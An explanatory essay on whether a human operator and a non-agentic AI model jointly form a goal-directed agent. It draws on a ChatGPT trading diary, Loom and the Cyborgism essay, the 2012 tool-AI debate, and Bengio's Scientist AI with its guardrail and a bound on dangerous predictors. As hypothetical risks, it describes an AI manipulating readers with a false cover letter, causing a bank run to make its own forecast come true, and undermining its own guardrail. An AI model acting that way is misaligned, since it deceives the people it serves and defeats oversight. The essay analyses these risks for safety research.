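# When a human operator and a non-agentic AI model together form a goal-directed agent

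## What a non-agentic model lacks, and what an operator adds

Some AI models only answer questions, estimate probabilities or continue a text, one query at a time. Part of their appeal is safety, since many worries about advanced AI concern systems that pursue goals, and these models do not seem to pursue any. But a person with a goal can ask such a model for the next step, take that step, describe what happened and ask again. Together, the two may then act much like the goal-seeking system that the model's builders wanted to avoid.

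A *goal-directed agent* here is a system that chooses actions because of their expected effect on some outcome, and would choose differently if those effects changed. A *non-agentic model* is one whose outputs are not selected for their effects on the world. The *operator* is the person who queries the model and decides what to do with its answers. *The pair* is the operator and the model considered as one system.

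A trading diary by nathanbsmith729 (2026), *Can ChatGPT Outperform the Market?*, records six months of this kind of partnership. The experimenter let ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, manage $100 of real money. The chatbot received the closing prices at the end of every trading day, and its answers determined which shares of very small companies to buy and sell. Once a week it could also reassess the whole account with Deep Research, a mode that searches the web at length. In early November the account fell to a low of about half its earlier peak, and it ended the six months at $82.88. The same $100 in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would have grown to $111.68.

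The experimenter had the money and brokerage account that ChatGPT lacked, but had agreed to let ChatGPT choose the trades. The project's code repository, *LLM Trading Lab*, gives its purpose as finding out whether a language model could beat the market at all, so the experimenter wanted an answer to that question and set profit as the goal for the arrangement. ChatGPT is not a purely non-agentic model, since a Deep Research run already takes many steps without a person. But it was used like one in the daily exchanges, where it answered a query and a human acted on the answer.

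Cases like this raise three questions:

1. Is the pair a goal-directed agent, or is the human the only agent present, with an unusually good instrument?
2. Which safety properties of the model carry over to the pair? A model may have no motives and give no weight to anything beyond its present answer, while the person who uses it plans months ahead.
3. Does checking the parts suffice? An auditor could examine the model alone and find no goals in it. That is a *component property*, true of one part by itself. Safety in use is a *system property*, true or false of the assembled whole.

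### The planning loop

Arbital's *Advanced nonagent*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, divides the work of a standard agent into five steps:

1. Observe the world.
2. Build a model of the world from the observations.
3. Forecast what each possible action, or each policy (a rule for acting), would lead to.
4. Choose among the policies with a utility function, which is a rule that gives every outcome a score.
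5. Carry out the chosen policy.

The agent then observes what happened, corrects its model and plans again. Repeating this loop lets it make progress even if it is often wrong. A system that planned once and then acted without checking the results would fail the first time something unexpected happened.

A model that answers single questions covers, at best, the middle of this loop. In the trading experiment, the operator did the observing by bringing the closing prices, and ChatGPT did the modelling and forecasting. The choosing is harder to assign to either one, because the operator set the rules and the standard of success, while ChatGPT applied them to particular shares. The operator's side did the acting, with help from code that enforced stop-losses by selling a holding once its price dropped to a set level. In scaffolded agents, such code takes over the operator's whole part and calls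 the model repeatedly. The operator's side also kept the memory by logging every trade and decision, since a model that starts each query afresh has no record of yesterday's plan unless somebody supplies one.

### Four parts of agency

*Decomposing Agency* (owencb, 2024) divides agency into four components. *Goals* are the things an agent acts to achieve, such as having a cup of tea. *Implementation capacity* is the ability to act, which might come from hands and legs or from money. *Situational awareness* is knowledge of the world that is relevant to the goal, such as where the kettle is. *Planning capacity* is the ability to find actions that serve the goal, which the essay describes as a function that takes a description of a situation and a goal and returns a description of a reasonably effective action.

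The essay argues that the four ingredients don't have to come from the same person. Its evidence is mostly from ordinary life, where people routinely supply one ingredient themselves and get another from somebody else. It is easy to assume that the four belong together because a healthy adult has them all.

| Arrangement | What the human holds | What the other party supplies | Familiar example |
|---|---|---|---|
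| Planning advisor | Goals, situational awareness, implementation capacity | Planning capacity | A coach who hears the client's account and suggests what to do |
| Planning oracle | Goals, implementation capacity | Situational awareness, planning capacity | A doctor who runs tests and prescribes treatment at home |
| Agentic tool | Goals, the broad view of the situation, the overall plan | Implementation capacity, with some local awareness and planning | An employee who builds a website to a brief |
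| Autonomous agent for a passive owner | Goals only | Everything else | The executor of a will |

Real uses of chatbots do not fit these rows exactly. Paul Conyngham, an Australian technology entrepreneur, wanted a cancer vaccine for his dog Rosie and paid a university laboratory to sequence the tumour's DNA. According to Information Age, he then asked a chatbot how scientists design personalised cancer vaccines and how he might use a list of mutations to find targets for one. The chatbot acted as a planning advisor, since Conyngham supplied the goal, the data and the means. Fortune (2026) reports that after a drugmaker refused to provide a promising treatment, a university institute used his data to make a custom vaccine in under two months. The trading experiment is closer to the planning oracle, because Deep Research gathered some of its own information.

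The operator can supply the goal even when he appears to be the model's tool. In March 2023 the designer Jackson Greathouse Fall told GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, that it was an entrepreneur with $100 and a single goal, to make as much money as possible. According to Fortune (2023), he offered to act as the "liaison between you and the physical world". But Fall had typed the goal into the prompt himself, and he could have typed a different one.

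The fourfold division has two difficulties that matter later. First, it does not settle where the agent ends. Money is implementation capacity that works by trade, and owencb leaves open whether the people and firms an agent pays are part of the agent. If Conyngham and his chatbot formed one agent, it is unclear whether the sequencing laboratory was part of it. Second, the component that plans may have ulterior motives. Planning without a stake in the outcome is possible in principle, since a person can work out how to burgle a house without wanting to do it. But owencb allows that developers may find it hard to build strong general planning without accidentally including a goal-directed element, and that they could include one on purpose.

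### Predictors, tools, oracles and myopic models

Four terms for supposedly harmless models recur in the literature, and they describe different aspects of a system.

A *predictor* is a non-agentic model that estimates how likely statements are, or how a text continues. Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and forecast without acting, is one example. In this debate, a *tool* is a system that calculates which action would best serve some purpose and displays the result for a person to use or ignore. The wiki entry *Oracle* defines an *oracle* as a system "putatively designed to safely answer questions, and only to answer questions". This definition specifies the system's job but not its inner workings. A model is *myopic* when its training or design counts only success on the present answer, not later effects.

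A myopic system may still be agentic, because it can choose its words for their effect within its short horizon. Suppose a forecaster is rewarded only for accuracy on today's question and can tell that announcing a bank run will cause one. It can then make its forecast accurate by announcing the run. Calling a system an "oracle" doesn't establish that it is non-agentic either, since a full agent could have a question-and-answer interface.

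### When text is the means of action

Arbital turns this last point into a warning. Suppose somebody takes an ordinary agent, removes every output except text, and resolves to treat the text only as suggestions. From outside, the planning loop looks broken, since nothing happens until a human decides to act, but the loop inside the program is intact. The program still produces whatever output it predicts will score highest. That output is now text, and the people who read it are one more part of the environment for the program to steer.

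Arbital contrasts this with a different design, which it also calls a planning oracle, though here the name refers to the way the program scores its plans. Write U for the utility of the outcome and π for the plan that the program prints. An ordinary agent picks the π with the highest

E[U | do(π)],

the utility to expect if the program prints π, whatever people then do with it. The planning oracle picks the π with the highest

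E[U | do(π), humans obey the plan],

the utility to expect if the program prints π and people carry it out.

A hypothetical example illustrates the effect of the extra condition. Plan A would save 100 lives if people followed it, but it is so tedious that they do so only 10% of the time. Plan B would save 60 lives, and people follow it 90% of the time. A third option is to send plan A with a frightening and false cover letter, which raises compliance to 95%. The ordinary agent scores the three options at 10, 54 and 95, so it sends the letter. The planning oracle scores them at 100, 60 and 100. The letter doesn't raise plan A's score because the oracle already assumes that people will follow the plan.

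The condition removes the pressure to manipulate the reader, which is a real gain, but it does not make the plan itself any milder. The program still ranks plans by what they would do to the world, which puts it at the very edge of what "non-agentic" can cover. If an operator follows every plan without exception, and the printed text has no other effects, the two expressions are equal, and the operator and program together carry out the plan that an ordinary agent with the same utility function would have chosen. The trading experimenter had promised nearly this degree of compliance.

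Arbital's other examples concern designs that change more than the output channel. An AI that only computes probabilities and never searches for a best policy might be unable to manage its own thinking, since deciding what to think next is a choice among actions. In that case it would be safe but, in Arbital's comparison, about as useful as a rock. An AI that only imitates humans might have to imitate their planning, which would bring back the dangers of planning. A system trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, might come to plan internally, where its designers cannot easily see it.

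These failures are hypothetical, and the worry about uselessness now looks weaker than the worry about imitation. Language models that learned mostly by predicting text have proved useful, although the strongest current ones have also had a good deal of reinforcement learning, so they are a poor test of what prediction alone can do. On imitation, the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points to GPT-3, an early large language model that could imitate agents well despite having learned only to predict text.

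### The tool AI exchange of 2012

Much of this vocabulary goes back to a dispute about the Singularity Institute, a small charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that the institute assumed powerful AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and has no reason to trick the driver.

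Karnofsky described the difference between an agent and a tool in terms of their instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed body of data D. The agent is then instructed to execute A, while the tool is instructed to summarise the calculation for the user, including what A would lead to and which other actions would score well. Since programmers can usually separate the calculation from what follows it, Karnofsky thought they could leave out the execution even in a very capable system. He sharply distinguished tools from the oracles that the institute discussed, which he read as agents confined to a box, because he held that a tool has no wants that confinement could frustrate.

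Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied the same year that the word "summarise" left most of the difficulty unstated. The full reason for a chess computer's move is a tree of billions of positions. If a program proposes a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, no human can confirm by inspection that the protein will fold as predicted. Somebody therefore has to specify what a good explanation is, and a program that selects explanations by their effect on the user's beliefs is selecting outputs for their effect on a person. He also doubted that tools were the natural form of software, since computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without asking anyone.

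Karnofsky's separation holds up well when people can check the program's answer. A driver can look at a route on a map and knows roughly where home is, so the route needs no persuasive explanation. With the DNA sequence, Yudkowsky's argument is stronger, because the operator must either trust the program or rely on an explanation that the program has optimised.

Karnofsky later became less confident in the tool approach. He announced the change in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), and Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* gives his reasons. Reinforcement learning seemed to make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool, and modern methods made it very hard to see how a program reaches its results. He had also noticed that AI researchers were not using the tool argument. He still thought the approach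 had some potential, but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

Google Maps is a less clear example of a non-agentic tool than it first appears. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* observes that directions are useful only because drivers follow them, and that when enough drivers do, the directions change the traffic. The essay calls such drivers "appendages" of the tool, and notes that routes that are best for each individual car can make an area more congested. This can happen even though the program only scores routes and each driver only wants to get home.

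## The view that the human remains the only agent

Some ways of using a model leave the choices to the person, unlike following Google Maps, which hands over the choice of route. On one view, the person is then the only one pursuing a goal. *Cyborgism* (2023), an essay by NicholasKees and janus, makes the fullest case for this view. It is about speeding up research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The word "cyborgism", coined by Connor Leahy of the alignment company Conjecture, means working so closely with a model that its text becomes part of a person's own thinking, while the person's preferences alone decide where the thinking goes.

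### A simulator and its missing pieces

The essay is about base models, which have been trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants. Such a model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program then draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. NicholasKees and janus call such a system a *simulator*, because repeated prediction plays out the situation in the text, much as repeatedly applying physical laws can play out the weather. If the text opens with a thief arguing before a judge, the model will produce lines for both of them, and nothing in its training favours the thief's escape over the judge's verdict.

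The essay found four gaps in the GPT models of early 2023. First, they lacked goal-directedness. An agent that is pushed off course heads back toward its goal, but changing a few words in a simulator's text may send the continuation in an entirely different direction. Second, the models lost coherence over long documents, partly because each mistake in the text became evidence that more mistakes should follow. Third, they had no grounding in the present, so a model had no way to determine the date unless the prompt contained it. Fourth, they were not robust, since small errors built up until the text no longer resembled anything in the training data.

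Developers treated these gaps as faults to repair. NicholasKees and janus objected that a model with all four repairs would be an autonomous agent, and that a good question-answering oracle would need nearly the same repairs. They proposed leaving the model as it was and having a person fill the gaps. A researcher already has a goal, remembers what came before, knows the date and can throw away a bad paragraph. They wrote that the person would be in control "because the human is the only one steering".

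The essay's description of what models can do is now out of date. The leading models of 2026 work as agents and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Developers have trained into them much of what people would supply under the essay's proposal. The proposal still makes sense for base models, but it is now a choice about how to work rather than a way around the limits of the technology.

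### How Loom works

The essay's main example is Loom, a program that janus built for writing with GPT-3. A session goes like this:

1. The operator writes an opening passage or loads an old one.
2. Loom has the model continue it several times. The continuations differ because the program draws tokens at random, and Loom saves each one as a branch of a tree.
3. The operator reads the branches, picks one, perhaps changes a few words, and prunes or ignores the rest.
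4. Loom generates new continuations from the end of the chosen branch. The operator can also return to any earlier point and grow the tree from there.

The finished text is a single path through the tree. The program's public repository, socketteer's *loom*, also lists commands for moving and merging branches and for changing the hidden notes that the model receives with a particular passage.

In the essay, janus reports that the choices usually came no more than a paragraph apart, with anywhere from fewer than five to about a hundred continuations per choice. The largest tree reached about 10,000 pages, its longest branch was about 300 pages, and janus wrote very little of the tree by hand. In *Multiversal views on language models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) described the tool's early development with five test users. They reported that curation made it easy to produce long, consistent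 stories, even though GPT-3 could take in only a limited amount of text at once.

These are enthusiasts' reports about their own tool, mostly on fiction. But some arithmetic makes them believable.

### What thirty choices can do

In *best-of-n* sampling, somebody draws n samples from a model, ranks them and keeps the best. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far this moves the output away from what the model would have produced unaided. For each text that the selection might yield, take the natural logarithm of its probability under selection divided by its probability under the model alone, then average over the texts that selection yields. The result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the divergence is at most

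ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula is easiest to derive when there are so many possible texts that outputs almost never repeat. Each text has a rank u between 0 and 1 in the operator's order of preference, scaled so that an ordinary sample is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of n samples then has probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density is the expression above. When outputs do repeat, the divergence is smaller. If a model can only print heads or tails with equal chances, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, however many samples the operator draws.

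| Samples per choice | Upper limit on divergence (nats) | Highest possible chance of beating a fresh sample | Average quality of the best sample, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 1.03 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 89% | 1.42 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 95% | 1.87 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99% | 2.51 |

The last column assumes that quality follows a normal distribution. No row shows a dramatic effect, and going from 8 samples to 100 adds only about one standard deviation. Loom is powerful because its operator chooses repeatedly. Beirami and colleagues also showed that when someone builds a text in blocks and picks the best of n for each, the limit for the whole text is the limit for one block times the number of blocks. Thirty choices among eight therefore allow up to 36 nats, or 52 bits. A single choice among complete drafts would need about 13 quadrillion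 drafts to have the same limit, while the Loom operator reads 240 short passages.

The same thing happens to quality. Suppose that a text's quality is the sum of the qualities of its thirty passages, which are independent and follow the same normal distribution. Picking the best of eight candidates for each passage raises the total, on average, by 42.7 times the standard deviation of a single passage. The standard deviation for a whole unselected text is only about 5.5 times that of a passage (the square root of thirty), so the selected text is 7.8 standard deviations better than the average unselected text. An unselected text would be that good about once in 300 trillion tries.

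Real passages aren't independent, and a good paragraph can lead a story into a dead end, so the true gain is smaller, but the general pattern holds. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that, for a simple additive reward, the number of samples needed to choose among whole texts grows exponentially with length, while choosing at each step avoids this. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test on 1,024 prompts in which a program did the choosing. Picking among four continuations every 16 tokens gave a higher worst-case reward than picking once among sixteen 256-token answers.

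In practice janus kept generating samples until one was good enough, rather than fixing the number in advance. Beirami and colleagues calculate that if a fraction w of the samples would pass, the divergence is ln(1/w) and the average number of draws is 1/w. An operator who accepts one passage in eight therefore moves the distribution by 2.08 nats per choice, or about 62 nats over thirty choices, while reading the same amount on average as before.

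All of this depends on the samples differing from one another. *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (2026) points out that a set of candidates is useful for automatic reranking only if it contains good alternatives. GPT-3's samples varied a great deal. *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games* puts the model's good output at around the "best of 20" and rates the other nineteen from mediocre to atrocious. Such uneven quality is a serious defect in a product that shows people one answer, but it suits an operator who is willing to discard nineteen samples to get a good one.

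Later training tends to remove this variety. *Generative AI mode collapse* describes how models lose diversity after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. Suppose such training raises average quality by one of the base model's standard deviations but cuts the spread to a quarter. The best of eight outputs would then average 1.36 of those standard deviations above the base model's mean, slightly below the 1.42 for the base model's own best of eight. Without selection, the tuned model would be better by one standard deviation. This helps explain why companies sell tuned models and why janus used base models almost exclusively.

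### Where the direction comes from

The best argument that the goal comes wholly from the person is that operators with different goals produce different texts with the same model. If one operator is writing in favour of a dam and another against it, and both start with the same eight continuations, their texts diverge at the first choice and move further apart with each later one. This fits the essay's account of agency, in which a single motivated step does little and the power lies in preferences that coordinate many steps. In Loom, only the operator's preferences coordinate the steps. The model learned to predict existing text, and its training did not reward it for making a worse prediction in order to steer the story.

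The text itself suggests another reading. The eight continuations on the screen haven't been selected for their effects, but the operator may choose which one to keep on that basis. If the operator always keeps the paragraph most likely to frighten voters, the text after thirty choices is optimised to frighten voters, and the model's lack of that aim doesn't protect readers.

The two readings are compatible, because one is about where the goal came from and the other about how it affected the text. *Cyborgism* accepts both. It states that the AI system is not an autonomous agent in any sense, but a footnote adds that "the system as a whole, Human + AI, functions as an agent". This is close to the idea of the extended mind, on which a tool can be part of its user's mind. So the essay's claim that only the human steers is best read as meaning that the human is the only source of aims.

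Even that claim needs qualifying, because 52 bits determine very little of a text. The writer Ted Chiang, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, estimates that a ten-thousand-word story takes about ten thousand choices and a hundred-word prompt about a hundred, so the program has to make the rest. By his measure, thirty hundred-word paragraphs involve 3,000 choices, of which the Loom operator made thirty.

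Gwern's *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* (2025) makes a similar calculation for an illustration made with the image generator Midjourney. Five to ten rounds of choosing among four images contributed fewer than 20 bits. The prompt, the style settings, thousands of earlier ratings and everything else brought the total to fewer than 65 bits. But Gwern argues that a perfect model could reach exactly the intended image in fewer than thirty such rounds. A few bits are enough for control if the samples differ in the ways the operator cares about.

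Any feature of the text that the operator does not attend to stays as the model wrote it. In *Cyborgism*, janus reports being able to constrain any feature of a story, but only a limited number at once, and did not choose the premises that some of the most striking passages grew from. Similarly, an operator who selects for clear argument might not notice that all eight continuations assume the same economic theory. Choosing among them cannot remove that assumption.

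*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* describes how a shared tilt of this kind, though not yet a goal, could acquire a direction. Suppose a GPT model finds an excellent way to explain a formula. People learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs, which enter the next model's training data and reinforce whatever computation produced it. Over several generations, training favours computations whose outputs lead people to write text that reinforces them, though nobody rewarded them for this effect. The operator's goal still governs the session, but the model is no longer neutral about which possibilities it supplies.

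### Speed and competition

Several comments under *Cyborgism* appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far a process can speed up when part of it cannot. If a model takes over a fraction p of the work and does it instantly, the whole goes faster by a factor of at most

S = 1/(1 − p).

Handing half the work to the model at most doubles the speed, and handing over 90% makes it at most ten times as fast. One commenter doubted that the method would speed up research by even 50%. In the Loom example, the operator reads 240 passages of 100 words each, or 24,000 words, to obtain a text of 3,000 words. At 240 words a minute, this reading takes 100 minutes, and a faster model doesn't shorten it.

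NicholasKees and janus hoped mainly for kinds of thinking that a person could not manage otherwise, rather than for faster work, and Amdahl's law has no bearing on those kinds of thinking. But they admitted that their evidence was largely anecdotal, and measured results from human-AI teams are a better guide to what a person adds. According to janus, GPT-3 had given little direct help with alignment research, though months of steering it had taught janus a good deal about how such models behave.

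Another commenter replied that the same limit applies to damage, since a pair that has to wait for a person at every step can't do harm quickly. This is a good reply about safety, but it concedes that the wait also limits the pair's usefulness. Going from ten times the speed to a hundred means raising p, the model's share of the work, from 0.9 to 0.99, so the person must give up nine tenths of the work they had kept. In Loom that work was choosing, which made the person the only one steering.

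People in a hurry will therefore be tempted to let a program choose, and fully automated agents may prevail. The defender of human steering in that exchange conceded that this would happen eventually but wanted to see how far people could get first. The essay predicts that powerful agents will take control from humanity unless people coordinate to prevent it, and its goal is to get as much useful research as possible done before then. The spread of agents since 2023 supports the objection, but the objection is about what people will build. It does not show that somebody who works with a simulator has given up any agency.

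### Tools that make agents easier to build

NicholasKees and janus were more worried that their work would help people automate the operator's role. They compare their problem to improving a missile. A better shape and finer aiming help up to a point, but because the wind is unpredictable, the designer eventually gains most by letting the missile correct its own course. Similarly, it will always be tempting to record how a skilled operator chooses and then automate the choosing. The records would be easy to use as training data, because each time an operator picks one continuation from eight, the log shows a preference for it over seven others. A session of thirty choices therefore yields 210 comparisons for training a substitute.

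Such substitutes exist. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) describes a method in which a learned scorer rates several short continuations and the model continues from the best one. This method obtains similar reward to best-of-n on whole answers with far fewer samples. In the Auto-loom mode of deepfates' *textile*, a recent program of the Loom type, the model generates branches, judges which one to continue and repeats this for up to 25 rounds, so the person can simply watch.

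The essay recommends avoiding public demonstrations, keeping the strongest tools private and abandoning a direction that looks too dangerous. It concedes that the better these barriers work, the less the tools are likely to speed up anyone's research. The code for both Loom and *textile* is public, so secrecy has done little in their case. A better defence of Loom is that it probably made little difference. Beirami and colleagues trace best-of-n with automatic scoring to work from 2020 and 2021, so the builders of agents did not need Loom to discover selection.

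### Operators whose aims change

If the operator is the only source of aims, it matters how the operator changes with long use. The history of the Loom interface is an odd case. In 2020, janus was playing out stories with GPT-3 through an earlier interface and already wanted one that could save branches. In one story, a character began to describe a "Loom of Time". Janus steered another character into asking about it, and a later branch contained an operating manual for the device, including principles for its operators. Janus then built Loom. By janus's account, the manual expressed an idea janus had already half formed and would not have appeared without janus's own choices. But janus had not expected a manual, and says that the purpose of a piece of writing almost always changes during the writing.

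Books also change people's purposes, and we don't usually say that a book has taken control of its reader. But one commenter, who had built a similar tool, wrote that the barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text had disappeared, that insults from invented characters could hurt, and that models tend to continue a gloomy line of thought once it has started. Another expected trouble to come less from a struggle for control than from an "emergent goal structure that wasn't really present in either part".

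Janus replied that Loom's display gives some protection, because a user who sees several continuations side by side can tell how arbitrary each one is. Janus also thought that only psychologically resilient people should work this way. These are impressions from a few heavy users, and they don't establish that the danger is real or that the display protects against it.

In their tests, Reynolds and McDonell observed that when an interface made it easy to generate text and hard to edit or rearrange it, users became passive and relied almost entirely on GPT-3's output. They responded by working on easier editing, notes kept outside the tree, and ways for a person to join separate branches by hand. A passive operator still picks every branch, so a reader could not detect the change from a log of the choices. The reader would have to check how little the operator writes and whether the operator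 ever rejects all the branches on offer.

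## The view that a predictor with no stake in outcomes stays safe in use

An operator who supplies all the goals still depends on the model having none of its own, because a model with hidden goals could mislead even a careful operator. The Scientist AI programme is an attempt to build a very capable model without goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as an alternative to AI agents, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio created LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument that the right kind of training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that misleads people in pursuit of a goal. "Disinterested" here means that the predictor has no stake in what its predictions bring about.

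### Three pillars of agency

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described three pillars of agency, each a matter of degree. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who cannot move, has none, however intelligent they are. *Goal-directedness* is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but one whose training puts double weight on one class does. *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

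The 2025 argument was that an AI needs all three pillars to escape human control in the ways its authors feared, so removing any one would prevent most such cases. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, but it is designed to have no goal-directedness and only one affordance, giving probabilities in answer to questions.

The pillars resemble owencb's four components of agency, and here too an operator can supply what the model lacks. Bengio and colleagues recognised from the start that even a language model trained only to predict text can serve a goal if a program puts that goal into the prompt at every step.

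### Learning from text without imitating it

Human writing is awkward training material for a system without goals. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Scientist AI* that people write to persuade, entertain or coordinate, and that much of what they write is false. A model that learns to continue their text picks up the habits of goal-seeking writers along with the facts.

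The proposed remedy is *contextualisation*, which turns each text into a record of who claimed what, where and when. For example, the false sentence "The Sun revolves around the Earth" becomes a true record that Ptolemy wrote it. If somebody flooded the internet with "the Earth is flat", an ordinary model would become more likely to repeat it, while a model trained on contextualised records would mainly learn more about the people who make this claim. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements enter the data as plain facts.

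This alone would make the system an expert on what people claim, but not on whether their claims are true. So whenever the data contain "A wrote x", training also makes the system estimate whether x is true, as one possible explanation of why A wrote it. A single fact can then help explain many documents. An operator can later ask for the probability that x is true, rather than for what somebody would write about x.

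The target of training is a *Bayesian posterior*, the set of probabilities that results from taking a broad prior belief and updating it on the evidence. Write P₀ for the prior, which gives more weight to simpler causal models of the world, and Dₙ for a fixed dataset of n records. The target for a statement y in a context x is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

The predictor, Q, is a neural network whose output Q(y | x) approximates this number. Calculating the number exactly is infeasible, so Q can be wrong, and Pₙ can also be wrong if the data are poor. Bengio and colleagues call the predictor honest in a narrower sense, meaning that its answers depend on the prior, the data and the available computing power, and not on whether anyone would like their effects.

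### Training that ignores consequences

The central requirement is *consequence-invariant training*, which means never rewarding, penalising or selecting a model based on the real-world effects of its outputs. This applies to the training objective, every update and the choice among saved versions. A company that trained two predictors and kept the one whose forecasts had led to higher profits would break the requirement, even if both had learned from the same data.

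The rule still allows the predictor to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Training may correct Q for misjudging how likely a bank run would be after a given announcement, but it may not reward or punish Q for causing one. People can add any later observations of what a forecast led to into the next predictor's data as ordinary records.

Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement as a symmetry. Take any reshuffling σ of the possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. An objective J is consequence-invariant if

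J(Q) = J(σQ)

for every such σ, where σQ answers each question as Q would answer the reshuffled version. An objective that favoured one future over an equally likely alternative would fail, because swapping the two futures would change the score.

Their example is a marker that moves left or right along a number line, one step at a time. It moves right with whatever probability the predictor announces, if that probability is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every announcement in that range is therefore accurate, so a predictor could steer the marker without ever being wrong. To steer it to +5, the predictor would have to announce more than 1/2 at both −3 and +3. But left and right are mirror images in this example, so a consequence-invariant predictor that announces 0.6 at −3 must announce 0.4 at +3. It therefore can't steer the marker to +5, but it could still pull it towards 0, which is its own mirror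 image. They acknowledge that the protection depends on how many such symmetries a situation has.

A partly trained network will make lopsided errors, so the requirement applies to the training process and not to every predictor produced along the way. Training could therefore still pass through a harmful predictor by accident.

### The scaffold and the guardrail

Q's answers go to a scaffold, which decides whether to release each one to the operators. The scaffold can also hold a goal, make plans and call other tools. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), the scaffold proposes installing a software patch and the predictor forecasts the likely consequences.

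The *guardrail* is the predictor again, this time answering a question about harm. The designers specify a harmful event H, and the scaffold compares the predictor's estimate of H if it releases an answer with the estimate if it withholds the answer. The comparison uses log-odds, where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)):

Δ = logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold).

Negative values count as zero. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the scaffold withholds the answer. Suppose the predictor gives H a probability of 0.10% if the scaffold withholds the answer and 0.15% if it releases it. Then Δ is about 0.41, so a threshold of 0.1 would block the answer and a threshold of 0.5 would allow it. The method assumes that withholding is the cautious choice, which may be false when a doctor needs an answer in an emergency.

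In 2025, Bengio and colleagues added that a guardrail should consider several readings of a safety rule and reject an action that would be harmful on any plausible one. When several different forecasts would each come true if released, *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) leaves the choice among them to the scaffold rather than the predictor. The safety argument requires explicit, audited criteria for that choice.

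### The bound on dangerous predictors

Because the guardrail relies on the predictor, a predictor that underrated harm at the right moments could disable it. Bengio and colleagues therefore ask how likely training is to produce such a predictor. They call a predictor *dangerous* if deploying it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of H, as judged by the ideal posterior Pₙ, by more than a limit that the designers set. Their theorem states that at every step of training

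Pr(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Both factors involve *loss bands*, groups of predictors whose answers differ from the ideal posterior by about the same total amount. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band among untrained networks with random weights. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band.

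In every band, the initial dangerous fraction is at most R_shell and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so the dangerous fraction during training is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is an average over the bands, weighted by how likely training is to be in each, so it has the same upper limit. If one random predictor in a billion were dangerous in the worst band, and training multiplied that fraction by at most a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

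The argument for a small R_shell is that the harms in question require many errors that fit together. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) compares this to winning at Go by playing random moves. If one move in a hundred is good enough and a win takes a hundred such moves, the probability of winning is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰.

In a second example, closer to real use, a predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to 100 initially healthy users. Suppose this harm requires the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 replies to each user, or 10,000 replies in all. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, then the dangerous fraction is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper gives this number only to convey a sense of scale.

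The same arithmetic can show how strongly training would have to favour the errors before the bound became useless:

| How training changes the chance of each error | C_bad | Bound on the probability of a dangerous predictor |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| Twice as likely | 10³⁰¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁶⁹⁹⁰ |
| Ten times as likely | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| A hundred times as likely | 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 |

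So C_bad can be astronomically large without doing damage, as long as training does not push hard towards each error. Consequence-invariance is the reason to expect that it won't, since nothing in the training signal shows whether a predictor is good at causing H.

### Errors with a common cause

The tiny number in the chatbot example depends on errors being independent, which the theorem does not require, and a single flaw can cause thousands of errors at once. Suppose that one random network in a million has a quirk that makes it underrate every kind of slow psychological harm, and that this is enough to make it dangerous. Then R_shell is at least one in a million, however many separate errors the harm requires. Bengio and colleagues argue that broad errors tend to raise the loss and so move a network to a different band. But R_shell is the highest fraction of dangerous networks in any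 band, including bands with high loss. A refined version of their bound handles this better, because it weights each band by how likely training is to be there.

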